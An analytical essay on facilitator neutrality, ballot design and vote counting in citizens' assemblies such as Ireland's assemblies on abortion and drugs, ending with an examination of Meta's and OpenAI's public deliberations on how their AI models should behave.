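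In *The Case for Principled Impartiality in a Hyper-Partisan World*, Carcasson (2022) later renamed the approach "principled impartiality" because people had taken "passionate impartiality" to mean a passion for being impartial. He answers the common objection that everybody has biases by treating impartiality as part of a professional role, which a biased person can still perform. He also concedes that every question or paraphrase departs from strict impartiality, and that a facilitator could avoid this only by never intervening. The weakness of the approach is that two conscientious facilitators could do opposite things and both cite the principle, because Carcasson says no technical rule settles conflicts between impartiality, democratic values and good information.

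Other theorists start from the power a facilitator has whether she wants it or not. Moore, in *Following From the Front*, calls facilitation a "black box" in the theory of deliberation. The theory values the "unforced force" of the better argument, yet somebody has to start the discussion, guide it and end it when time runs out. Moore thinks this tension is greatest at the end of a meeting, when the facilitator must bring about a conclusion that is supposed to come from the group. The political theorist Claudia Landwehr calls facilitators "intermediators". According to Huttunen, whose study of facilitators builds on her work, Landwehr judges them mainly by whether they include everyone and keep a range of opinions under discussion.

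Oliver Escobar, who studies participation at the University of Edinburgh, goes furthest. In a conversation with the facilitator Rosa Zubizarreta, he argues that the facilitator's job is to alter the power inequalities people bring into the room (Zubizarreta and Escobar (2024), *Opening the black box*). He rejects the idea that an unfacilitated conversation is natural and a facilitated one artificial, because people differ in rhetorical skill and an open discussion favors the more skilled. The man who took over in Magdeburg is an example. But the argument shows only that doing nothing has effects too. It doesn't establish which inequalities a facilitator should correct, or by how much, and a participant who loses speaking time may reasonably ask who gave the facilitator that authority.

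All of these writers would object to a facilitator who recommended an option. They disagree about whether she should give extra help to a participant the others ignore. In the polling tradition, facilitators offer everyone the same chance to speak. Sprain and Carcasson accept some extra help as a justified departure from impartiality, and Escobar considers it the purpose of the job.

Participants may prefer moderators who intervene little. In *Democratic Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, Sanchini (2022) compared moderation styles in a laboratory experiment modelled on deliberative polling, with students as participants. They most liked a passive moderator who prevented anyone from dominating and otherwise did not intervene. The style of moderation also changed the results significantly, unlike in the comparison by Farrar and colleagues. However, Sanchini's active moderator helped participants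 form their preferences on the topic, which goes further than managing turns.

### Four difficult moments

Facilitators face the disagreement when, for example, a participant falsely claims that the city already charges lorries. A facilitator who strictly followed the duty to state no view would leave the correction to other participants, the briefing materials or the experts. Carcasson's centre found this unsatisfactory when an activist group brought talking points full of exaggerations and false information to one of its projects. Sprain and Carcasson suggest that the facilitator ask whether anybody knows of conflicting evidence, or point to the briefing materials. The organizers can then research the disputed facts for the report or the next meeting.

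Pointing to the booklet is safer if an advisory group from opposing sides has approved it, because the facilitator isn't relying on her own authority. But she can correct only the claims she recognizes as doubtful, and people tend to look harder at claims they dislike. A facilitator who favours the driving charge could follow the rule faithfully and still question the charge's opponents more often than its supporters.

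Sprain and Carcasson describe four steps a facilitator can take when a view is missing or ignored. She can ask to hear from somebody who hasn't spoken, ask the group which perspectives are missing, ask someone to speak for an absent person such as a small business owner, or voice the missing perspective herself and ask for reactions. They acknowledge that each step is a little less impartial than the one before. They also say that the missing view is often a conservative or business one, so the practice need not favour the left.

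A facilitator who voices an absent person's perspective does something close to what the Yale scripts required when they backed an unpopular option. Those scripts also endorsed the option, so arguing on behalf of an absent person might have less effect. The facilitator still has to decide whom to imagine, and a shopkeeper who fears losing customers would take a discussion of a driving charge in a different direction from a child with asthma.

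Abusive remarks look easier, because hardly anybody thinks a facilitator should ignore them. Dom Ward, who has worked on the British and Scottish climate assemblies, said in an interview with a colleague at Involve that he is impartial about content but not neutral when someone's behaviour does harm (Walker-Dawson, *Q&A*). He first reminds people of the guidelines the group agreed on, sometimes just with a look around the table, and intervenes directly if that fails.

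Most of the cases that trouble him are careless stereotypes rather than deliberate insults, and he worries about wrongly assuming that someone feels hurt. On some subjects, a facilitator also can't separate content from behaviour. In a discussion of immigration, a remark that newcomers bring crime may both insult a person at the table and state a position on the question. A facilitator who stops it protects one participant but removes an argument. Sprain and Carcasson mention critics who say that demands for civility can silence dissent, which could happen here.

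Nobody in this debate wants the facilitator to answer when a participant asks "What do you think?" Ward calls it a myth that facilitators have no views. He explains his role at the start, which should make a later refusal easier to understand. Refusing to answer isn't enough to keep a view hidden, though, because people can take a nod as agreement, as Ward had to learn. A facilitator who says "I have an opinion, but it isn't my job to share it" is at least telling the truth, while a claim to have no opinion would probably be false.

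### What an outsider can check

Sponsors, critics and participants need a standard they can check without trusting the facilitator. The table lists the evidence each version would require.

| Standard | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| She has no view | Her own answers to the questions | She may conceal a view |
| She states no view | A recording of the group | Audio misses nods and raised hands |
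| She has no effect on the result | Many groups, with people and facilitators assigned at random | Can't detect a lean that all facilitators share |
| She runs a fair process | A recording, and rules written beforehand | People disagree about which rules are fair |
| She uses her power openly | A recording, and her reasons for each intervention | She may not notice her own habits |

The usual checks on facilitators come from inside the organizer's team. At the Australian Citizens' Parliament, 150 people sat at 23 tables, each with its own facilitator. *The unsung heroes of a deliberative process* (Hardy, Fisher and Hartz-Karp, 2013) describes how two or three "floor walkers" listened in, each covering eight to eleven tables, and reported by walkie-talkie to a coordinator. The table facilitators also met every evening to discuss the day. But the messages the team recalls were about tables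 that couldn't hear or needed more time. A floor walker with eight tables would probably miss a slanted summary at one of them.

Sprain and Carcasson rely on openness and reputation. Their centre presents its background materials as unfinished, so that participants can challenge them, and they recommend publishing all the raw data from a meeting. A centre that depends on local trust has good reason to avoid appearing biased. These safeguards work for influence that participants notice, but publishing the notes won't reveal what a participant never got to say.

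A written discussion leaves a better record than a spoken one. During one consultation on debt collection, RegulationRoom's moderators posted 250 responses to 956 comments, and anybody could see which comments they hadn't answered. The moderators were students who logged in separately, so their instructors could compare them, but the public couldn't because every reply was signed "moderator".

With recordings, an outsider could test whether facilitators reveal their opinions. The organizer would ask facilitators for their views beforehand, as the Tanzanian organizers did, and independent readers would then guess each facilitator's view from a transcript. If 25 facilitators were about evenly divided between two options, random guessing would give 12 or 13 correct answers on average. It would give 18 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the facilitators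 were revealing their views. The transcripts would need to omit the participants' opinions, because readers might otherwise base their guesses on what the group concluded.

Checking fairness is harder because the field has no agreed criteria. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* reports that no standards exist for appropriate facilitation, even as demand for it grows, and that facilitators may simply offer the method they know. An organizer can make up for this by writing specific rules in advance. "Include everyone" is too vague to check, but someone with a recording can check "before summarizing, invite anyone who hasn't spoken to contribute". Passionate impartiality is a safeguard only when organizers turn it into rules like this one, because otherwise it can justify almost any intervention after the fact. The duty to state no view is narrower but easier to enforce,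 and both are worth having.

### Software as the neutral facilitator

If people can't be neutral, software might seem a better facilitator because it has no career or vote. In 2017 Dominik Wyss and Simon Beste described Sophie, an artificial facilitator for online deliberation. They wanted it to improve the exchange of arguments and counter motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes.

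In *Online Deliberation with the Neutral, Unbiased and Artificial Facilitator*, Alnemr and Niemeyer use Sophie to ask how much neutrality matters, and conclude that neither human nor artificial facilitators can attain it. Their argument is conceptual and compares two accounts of how discussion improves thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, careful thinking, and on his account participants need help to slow down, which makes an unbiased facilitator attractive. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue instead that reasoning has a social function. People are biased when they defend their own side but better at finding faults in other people's arguments, so a group that disagrees can correct its members' biases. If Sperber and Mercier are right, a group needs real disagreement more than it needs a neutral facilitator, and a facilitator who smooths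 over disagreement does harm even if she is unbiased.

The Yale experiment also supports the conclusion about neutrality. A simple program with no opinions built in could enforce a strict rule on speaking turns, but in one of the two votes such a rule moved students toward the minority option. The designer who picks the rule therefore has influence. Designing a facilitator like Sophie requires many more such decisions, including what counts as a good argument and when a participant is reasoning badly.

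Alnemr objects in *Emancipation cannot be programmed* that experts make these decisions without the citizens affected, and that citizens can't scrutinize the result. She wants such facilitators to be designed more democratically. Scrutiny is possible in principle, and in one respect it is easier than with a person. A tester can give a program the same discussion twice, with Amira's and Paul's positions exchanged, and see whether the summary treats them alike, while a human facilitator would remember the first discussion. But the tester needs access to the exact program that the group used, and its owner may have reasons to refuse.

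## Drafting ballot options and final recommendations

The facilitator who turned Amira's objection into a condition was summarizing one exchange at one table. An assembly with 14 tables produces hundreds of notes over several weekends, but its members can vote on only a few dozen lines of text. Somebody has to group the notes by subject, merge similar ones, rewrite them in language a government can use, decide the order of the votes and set the majority a proposal needs.

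Merging proposals can eliminate one of them without anybody rejecting it. Suppose one table discussing the driving charge asks for night buses, another for cheaper fares and another for more routes. An organizer who needs to shorten the list could reasonably combine these as "improve public transport". Nearly everyone would vote for that, and the city could then claim to have done it without running any night buses.

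### One set of opinions, three results

The order of the votes can change the result even if the ballot wording is fair. Suppose 100 members are voting on a constitutional clause. Forty want to delete it, 35 want to replace it and 25 want to keep it. The 40 who favor deletion would rather replace the clause than keep it, while everyone else considers deletion the worst outcome. If members always vote for their favorite of the options offered, the result depends on the design of the ballot.

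| Ballot design | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | Delete 40, replace 35, keep 25 | Delete |
| "Change it or not?", then "Delete or replace?" | 75 to 25 for change, then 60 to 40 for replacing | Replace |
| "Replace it or not?", then "Delete or keep?" | 65 to 35 against replacing, then 60 to 40 for keeping | Keep |

Replacement is the easiest result to defend, because it would beat deletion by 60 to 40 and the existing clause by 75 to 25. With the single question, the winner is an option that 60 members like least. Starting with "Replace it or not?" eliminates the most widely acceptable option because few members rank it first.

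Replacement wins in the middle row only if enough of the 25 members who lost the first vote support it in the next one. If *x* of them prefer replacement and the rest vote for deletion, replacement wins when:

35 + x > 40 + (25 − x), or x > 15

So at least 16 of the 25 must prefer replacement. If all 25 abstain because they want no change, deletion wins by 40 to 35.

Irish organizers have drafted ballots in two formats for deciding whether to keep, delete, or replace a constitutional clause. The Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot Paper on the Constitution*, a draft about a clause on women's life in the home, lists all three options under one question. The April 2017 ballots on abortion split the same choice into two votes.

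### Ireland's ballots on abortion

An earlier Irish body, the Convention on the Constitution, agreed its ballot papers and voted on them in a single Sunday morning, according to a note by the Citizens' Assembly. Mary Laffoy, who chaired the assembly on abortion, told the Oireachtas committee that she did not want to rush the vote in a half-day session, so she added a fifth weekend for it. The assembly's transcript of that weekend (2017) and its official account show who did what.

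| Step | Who did it | What members could change |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest issues for the ballot | Members, after the fourth weekend | Everything |
| Group the suggestions | The secretariat | They could propose additions |
| Write the wording and set the order of votes | The chair and her expert advisers, with input from a steering group of members | Wording, if the chair put the change to a vote |
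| Define a majority | Parliament, with details settled by the chair | Nothing in practice |
| Choose wider policy recommendations | The chair, from members' written comments | They did not vote on these |

Laffoy estimated that her team spent about 15 hours on the ballot paper. Members received a draft before Easter and discussed it at their tables before each vote. Facilitators read out many of the tables' questions and could have reworded members' points in doing so, but members could also speak for themselves. Facilitators and note takers left the room during voting, and a retired election official oversaw the secret ballots and the count.

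The first three ballots concerned Article 40.3.3, which contains the Eighth Amendment and later clauses on travel and information.

| Question | Votes |
|---|---|
| Keep the article in full? | Keep 12, don't keep 79 |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | Delete 39, replace or amend 50, no opinion 2 |
| Let parliament decide the law, or set limits in the constitution? | Parliament 51, constitution 38, no opinion 3 |

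These results are very close to the invented example. Suppose that all 12 members who wanted to keep the article then voted to replace or amend it. Only 38 of the 50 votes for replacement would then have come from people who wanted change, so a single question with three options could have given 39 votes for deletion, 38 for replacement and 12 for keeping. If the two members who gave no opinion had been among those 12, replacement would have led by 40 to 39. The ballots were secret, so nobody knows how those 12 members voted, but a single question might well have produced a different winner. The practical difference would have been smaller than it sounds, because the next ballot let supporters of deletion vote to give parliament full control, which many of them wanted.

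### Members' objections

The choice between deleting and replacing the article also caused the sharpest dispute. In *Explanation of Wording on Draft Ballot 2* (2017), the script for her introduction, Laffoy listed three consequences that might follow if the article were simply deleted. She relied on a paper by the barrister Brian Murray, who thought that parliament would probably gain full control, but she added that the implications of recommending deletion "would be uncertain". That afternoon, a member speaking for 13 people complained that Laffoy had stressed Murray's paper just before the vote without presenting other opinions. Laffoy said her words had been accurate and refused to hold the vote again. Other members objected to lobbying in the room, and one said he was angry at the suggestion that they had been misled.

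The result would have reversed if six members had changed sides, so the complaint deserved a serious answer. But some of the 13 had probably voted for deletion already. Laffoy told members that either option could lead to a more liberal law or a stricter one. Her introduction was accurate but somewhat lopsided, because she spelled out the legal risks of deletion but said much less about the risks of a replacement that nobody had yet written.

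The Citizens' Assembly's draft of the next ballot referred to "termination of pregnancy and any rights of the unborn". One member pointed out that it omitted the mother and said the options would "funnel us into voting on abortion and the rights of the unborn only", although the article had wider effects. Members agreed by a show of hands to add the rights of the pregnant woman, and the final ballot paper included them.

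Another member wanted to remove "any rights of the unborn" from the option that gave parliament control. The lawyers warned that a court might then find such rights elsewhere in the constitution and use them to limit parliament. Laffoy first said that members would have to vote on the proposed changes, then decided that she was "not going to put that as a proposition". Her reason was defensible, because the change would have made the two options differ in substance as well as in who would decide. But it meant that members heard a legal opinion on the amendment and did not vote on it. In 2018 Irish voters approved the words "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy", which do not mention the unborn. This shows that the member had proposed a realistic option, though it doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong in 2017, when the courts' view was uncertain.

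Members had more success on Sunday, when they considered the reasons for which abortion should be lawful. The draft listed eight, and the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 4B* ended up with 13. Members added socio-economic reasons and replaced "available on request" with "no restriction as to reasons", because some found the original phrase flippant. They also disagreed about whether a risk to health had to be "serious" and whether to separate physical from mental health. The lawyers advised against letting a majority delete either version, since this would stop other members from voting for the wording they preferred. The ballot therefore included all the versions:

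| Reason for a lawful abortion | "Serious risk" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health of the woman | 93% | 79% |
| Mental health of the woman | 90% | 78% |
| Health of the woman | 91% | 78% |

Removing one word lowered support by 12 to 14 percentage points. Showing both versions on the same page may have exaggerated the difference, but an organizer who chose only one version would have considerably influenced the figure that reached parliament.

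### Adding up votes and setting thresholds

For each reason, members could choose "never", up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, up to 22 weeks, or no time limit. Of the 64% who supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, 48% chose 12 weeks, 44% chose 22 weeks and 8% chose no limit. As shares of everybody who expressed an opinion, this gives:

| Never | Up to 12 weeks | Up to 22 weeks | No time limit |
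|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

"Never" would have won if the organizers had treated these as four rival options. Instead, as Laffoy had explained before the vote, they added the last three together. This was reasonable, because a member who accepted abortion up to 22 weeks would presumably prefer a 12-week limit to a ban. On the same assumption, 12 weeks was the longest limit with majority support, since only 33% wanted to go further.

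Parliament required a simple majority of members present and voting. A higher threshold can cause problems when votes depend on one another. Under the 80% rule that Redman uses for his panels, the Irish members would have agreed not to keep the article (87%) but not on whether to replace it (56%) or what should replace it (57%). Parliament would have learned that the members wanted a change, but little about which change they wanted.

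### A one-vote margin on cannabis

Ireland's assembly on drugs met for its final weekend in October 2023. Keegan (2023) reported in *Citizens' Assembly On Drug Use Vote For Health-Led Approach To All Drugs* that, before voting began, some members called the process managed and undemocratic. The chair, Paul Reid, a former head of the health service, told them to ignore commentary from outside the room.

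Members first had to choose between one policy for all drugs and a "hybrid" model with different policies for different drugs. A single policy would have required them to treat cannabis the same as cocaine. Newstalk (2023) reported that 58.6% supported the hybrid model. On cannabis, 39 members chose a "comprehensive health-led approach" and 38 chose legalization and regulation, according to The Journal. One member complained afterward that nobody had explained the voting properly. Several people had marked only one of the five options on the ballot instead of ranking them. Reid and his colleagues did not accept the complaint.

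If the organizers counted the votes as in Irish elections, they eliminated the least popular option and transferred its votes to those members' next choices. A ballot with only one option marked drops out of the count when that option is eliminated. Bolton, in *Citizens' Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs*, puts the number of members at 87, so about ten are missing from the final count of 39 to 38. Some may have abstained or left early, but two more votes for legalization from that group would have reversed the result, so the misunderstanding behind the complaint could have decided the vote. A practice ballot on a trivial question would have revealed it in ten minutes.

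The winning option was also open to interpretation. Newstalk explained that possession would remain illegal, with little or no chance of a criminal conviction. In its summary, the Citizens' Assembly said that members recommended "decriminalisation for people found in possession of drugs for personal use". The two descriptions are compatible if the law keeps the ban but removes the criminal penalty. Still, a minister who wanted to do little and a campaigner could each quote the description that suited them.

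### Lawyers and members' proposals

France's climate convention had a legal committee that helped members write legal text, whereas Laffoy told the Irish members that drafting a replacement for the article was not their role.

Lawyers have influence whether the legal text is written during the assembly or by officials afterwards. If members want to restrict advertising for polluting products, a lawyer has to define "polluting", which determines whether the rule covers small cars as well as large ones. When the text is written during the assembly, members can object to it before they go home. But the French proposals included legal text, and the government still carried out only a fifth of them unchanged.

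### Joint statements and secret ballots

A group can also write its conclusion together instead of voting on options, which lets members choose their own words and record their reasons. However, a quiet dissenter may accept a sentence she dislikes to avoid holding everyone up, and the person who writes down the text has more influence than the others, as the note taker in Magdeburg did. A secret ballot protects the dissenter, but she has to choose among options that somebody else wrote.

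*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) compared the two methods experimentally. In November 2006, 135 Finns read information, heard a panel of experts and discussed in small groups whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that decided by secret ballot or groups that wrote a joint statement. Because everyone had the same question and preparation, the experiment isolates the effect of the decision method.

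With so few people, though, it can detect only a large effect on opinion. If support is evenly divided and each method has about 67 participants, the margin of error for the difference in support is:

1.96 × √(0.25/67 + 0.25/68) ≈ 17 percentage points

Members of the same group also influence one another, which makes the true margin wider. A second article on the experiment, *Deliberation and civic virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2010), examines knowledge, trust and willingness to take political action. These outcomes matter to anyone who wants better citizens, but they don't show which method represents a group's views more faithfully.

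In the Irish assembly, members discussed the ballot wording together, settled changes to it by a public show of hands, and then voted in secret. Pressure from other members could therefore affect which options appeared on the ballot, but not the vote itself. Voting on disputed amendments by secret ballot would have prevented this, though it would have made the day longer.

### Keeping members in control of the text

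The Irish members clearly improved their ballot, which is a good argument for letting members write or at least amend the text. But they found it hard, and one wrote on Saturday afternoon, "I am now so confused I don't know how to get there". Members need lawyers to explain what a phrase would do, but the chair alone should not be able to block an amendment. An assembly could have the lawyers explain their concerns about a change, then require a vote on it if, say, ten members support it.

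Minority reports let the losing side explain why it disagreed, which vote totals don't show. Laffoy promised that her report would include "dissenting voices", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*. In the cannabis vote, which split 39 to 38, the minority's reasons would have been nearly as useful to parliament as the majority's.

Publishing drafts lets outsiders check how a text changed. The Irish assembly published its draft and final ballots, the chair's scripts and full transcripts of the public sessions, so anyone can see which words members added and which amendment the chair refused. The table discussions were private, which protects members but hides how each question came to be raised in the public sessions.

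The step from members' notes to the first draft is the hardest to check. Members of the abortion assembly used a form to comment on wider policy, and Laffoy chose five recommendations from their comments, including better sex education and equal access to obstetric care. Members had also asked for decriminalization, which is not among the five. Her report printed all the comments word for word, so readers can count how many members asked for decriminalization and judge her choice.

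Organizers could number every note and list the recommendation it led to, or the reason for dropping it. They could also give the same notes to two teams that work separately, then compare the teams' lists of proposals. Any proposal that appears on only one list depends on who sorted the notes. Before voting, members could decide whether to include it.

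## Deliberations that AI developers sponsor about their own models

An AI developer that asks the public how its chatbot should behave has a commercial interest in the answer. It usually chooses the question, and it alone decides what to change. The chair of the Irish assembly could refuse an amendment, but she had no product at stake, and parliament decided what to do with the result.

Meta and OpenAI have each published enough about one such process for readers to follow it from question to decision. In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin leads. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In 2025, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people for their views on matters covered by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective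 alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company did with the answers.

| Step | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Meta | OpenAI |
| Recruiting | YouGov, a polling company | OpenAI |
| Preparing the material | Meta and Stanford, with checks by an advisory committee | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the sample answers |
| Leading the discussion | Automated moderator on Stanford's platform | No discussion |
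| Analysing | Stanford | OpenAI's researchers and models |
| Publishing | Stanford | OpenAI, including the data |
| Deciding what to change | Meta | OpenAI |

Each company controlled the first and last steps. Meta brought in outsiders for the steps in between, while OpenAI did nearly everything itself. OpenAI's participants never spoke to one another, so its process was closer to a detailed survey than to a mini-public.

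### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta has held five events, which it calls Community Forums. The table's figures come from Meta, except for the size of the metaverse forum, which comes from *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 257 | 5 | Climate misinformation |
| 2022 | 6,342 | 32 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) |
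| October 2023 | 1,545 | 4 | Principles for how generative AI engages with users |
| October 2024 | 887 | 5 | How AI agents should provide proactive, personalized experiences, and how agents and users should interact |
| November 2025 | 503 | 2 | How people should use AI agents, and where users see most value in them |

Meta considers a topic suitable if it is important, involves hard trade-offs and affects a whole area of governance instead of a single product. The last condition keeps the discussion general, but it also excludes a forum on whether to withdraw a particular chatbot. The 2024 question was how agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, should be proactive and personalized. This wording assumes that they should be both. Someone who wants an agent to wait for instructions would have to object to the question itself, much as members of Britain's climate assembly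 had to object to the 2050 date.

The clearest example of Meta using a forum's results comes from its metaverse forum. Meta writes that the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds on Horizon, its virtual reality platform. Participants did not suggest speech detection, which was already on the agenda along with video capture and visible or invisible moderators. Their views may still have been decisive, but only Meta knows whether it would have added the tool anyway.

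For the 2023 forum, YouGov surveyed 16,344 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the countries Meta had chosen. About a third were interested. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to the forum, and 1,545 took part. Another 1,108 formed a control group that answered the same two surveys without receiving any material or joining a discussion.

Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. The automated moderator managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and moved the group through the agenda. Between sessions, participants put questions to a panel of experts. The advisory committee that checked the briefing materials also supplied many of these experts, so if its members shared a blind spot, neither the materials nor the panel was likely to correct it.

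Chang and colleagues go too far in describing the participants as highly representative and the results as generalizable to each country's population, because the participants had signed up to answer online surveys and then volunteered for a weekend on AI. About 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after its release. Statistical weights can correct for differences in age, sex and education, but not for interest in chatbots.

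### What participants wanted from chatbots in 2023

The forum asked several questions about romantic relationships with chatbots. The table shows the share in favour of three proposals after the discussion.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
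| Let users interact with chatbots in any legal way, informed or not | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

The first and third proposals are in tension, yet a majority of Brazilian participants supported each, and at least 42% must have supported both (78 + 64 − 100). These participants may have seen no conflict, since the first proposal is about how companies train chatbots and the third is about what users may do. But a company that wanted to restrict romantic chatbots could cite the support for the first proposal, and one that wanted to sell them could cite the support for the third. The organizers who wrote the proposals therefore had a good deal of influence over which conclusions the results could support.

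The wording may also have shaped the forum's best-known finding. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports a recurring theme of the forums, that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. In 2023, seven of the proposals already included the condition that the user is informed, so participants did not have to think of it, and agreeing to it was the easiest way to express a qualified yes. Romance was an exception. In every country, more people opposed the informed version than supported it.

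Some results were inconvenient for Meta. Compared with the control group, participants in all four countries became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. The difference ranged from 0.46 points in Germany to 1.15 in Brazil on a scale from 0 to 10, and was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. Participants became more willing to allow it if users knew and could delete their history. Together, these results restrict what a company can do secretly but give it public backing to use past conversations openly.

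The share of participants who thought that AI has a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 points in each country, and more participants had tried a chatbot by the second survey. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra chatbot use to the forum, but they compare participants with the control group only on the policy proposals. Chatbots were spreading quickly at the time, so part of either increase might have happened without the forum. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, which suggests that the material was not simply promotional.

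The control group is a strength of the design, since most mini-publics have none. But uneven participation undid YouGov's random assignment of volunteers to the two groups. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group finished the second survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed before the discussion. Future participants rated the proposal to allow informed users any use, including romance, at 3.77 on average, compared with 4.83 in the control group. Afterwards the averages were 4.31 and 4.76. Chang and colleagues count the narrowing of this gap as an effect of the forum, but some of it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low answers to rise when people answer the same question again.

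Across all four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 7. So the forum probably changed opinions, but on most proposals its effect was too small to detect.

### Reshuffling and parallel shifts

A company's critics might suspect that its briefing pushed everyone in one direction. Goyal and colleagues used data from the 2022 and 2023 Meta forums to study the related question of whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom or shifts everyone's views in parallel.

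They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of participants. If Ana supported a proposal more strongly than Ben before the discussion and still does afterwards, the pair has kept its order. If Ben is now the stronger supporter, the pair has swapped:

τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means the final order is unrelated to the first. Invented answers from four people show what the measure can detect.

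| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Average | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | |
| Parallel shift | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Reshuffling | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.33 |

In the real data, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Deliberation therefore did reshuffle opinions. The effect was consistent but small, which is easier to see if τ is converted into the share of pairs that swapped, (1 − τ) / 2:

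| Forum | Pairs that swapped, control group | Pairs that swapped, participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35% | 38% |
| 2023 | 31% | 34% |

These shares use the median τ across questions, after Goyal and colleagues broke ties with a small random number. Answers to such questions are unstable. About a third of the pairs swapped order even among people who only answered the survey twice, and deliberation added two or three percentage points to that share. The results for different questions also came from the same participants, so 69 out of 71 is weaker evidence than 69 separate experiments would be.

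Goyal and colleagues think the extra reshuffling reflects genuine reconsideration, but it could also come from influence inside the small groups. If a persuasive speaker moved one group toward a proposal and another speaker moved a second group away from it, the overall order would change even if nobody had weighed the arguments carefully. In 2023 the participants met in 792 small groups, so there were many opportunities for groups to move in different directions. Tired participants who answered the second survey carelessly would produce the same pattern.

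Goyal and colleagues have more direct evidence of what happens in a room from a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. A language model rated whether each of 6,232 statements supported or opposed the proposal under discussion. In rooms where the statements were on average half a point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, support rose by about 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. The relationship was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples, and slightly weaker among people who had said nothing. They do not claim that the statements caused the change, because participants might have made up their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

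If opinions shifted in the same direction in every room, that would more directly suggest the influence of something all the rooms shared, such as the booklet, because different speakers push rooms in different directions. In the 2023 results, the best candidates for such a shift are the changes in opinion on chatbots' use of past conversations, which went the same way in all four countries. A booklet that put too much emphasis on privacy could have caused them.

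That does not prove the booklet influenced participants. They may have learned something true about what chatbots store, or the same objection may have occurred to people in every room. Measuring the booklet's influence would require a second, equally defensible version, and the organizers used only one. The control group received no information at all, so comparing participants with it measures the combined effect of the reading, the experts and the discussion.

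The reshuffling is also not evidence that the material was fair. The last row of the invented example has the same τ as the row above it, although average support has risen by two points. Goyal and colleagues designed the measure to ignore such shifts. Steady averages would not show that the booklet was fair either, because leaving out an argument might have prevented a change.

Two of the researchers, Gelauff and Ashish Goel, also contributed to Stanford's report for Meta and work with the teams that built the discussion platform. Their access made the study possible, but an outside group would have less reason to prefer the more flattering explanation of the reshuffling.

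### From a public preference to the Model Spec

OpenAI's process is easier to trace because the company explained what it did with disagreement. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, OpenAI had already described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour. For the exercise published that August, it recruited a similar number of people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. The process then had four stages:

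1. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer, and generated four answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the choices.
3. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared its rankings with the participants'.
4. Where they differed, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the Spec, which then went to internal review.

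Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with the Spec. If the figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with a participant 50% of the time on average. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the document contributed.

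The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, lists the decisions on three proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content written for a broad audience | Adopted | The new wording makes clear that the rule covers any topic, politician or party |
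| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but safeguards needed more work |

This vendor's summary is a weak source, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own account. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary, also reports a change to the political guidelines. OpenAI writes that its reviewers considered whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. It also mentions targeted political persuasion as a danger that participants were not asked to weigh.

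The adopted change was modest. The previous wording already allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group, and the new wording mainly clarified what that covered. OpenAI distinguishes such clarifications from changes of principle. It also says it is less likely to accept proposals about rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority, especially the rules it sets for its whole platform, so the public has the most influence over the rules with the least authority.

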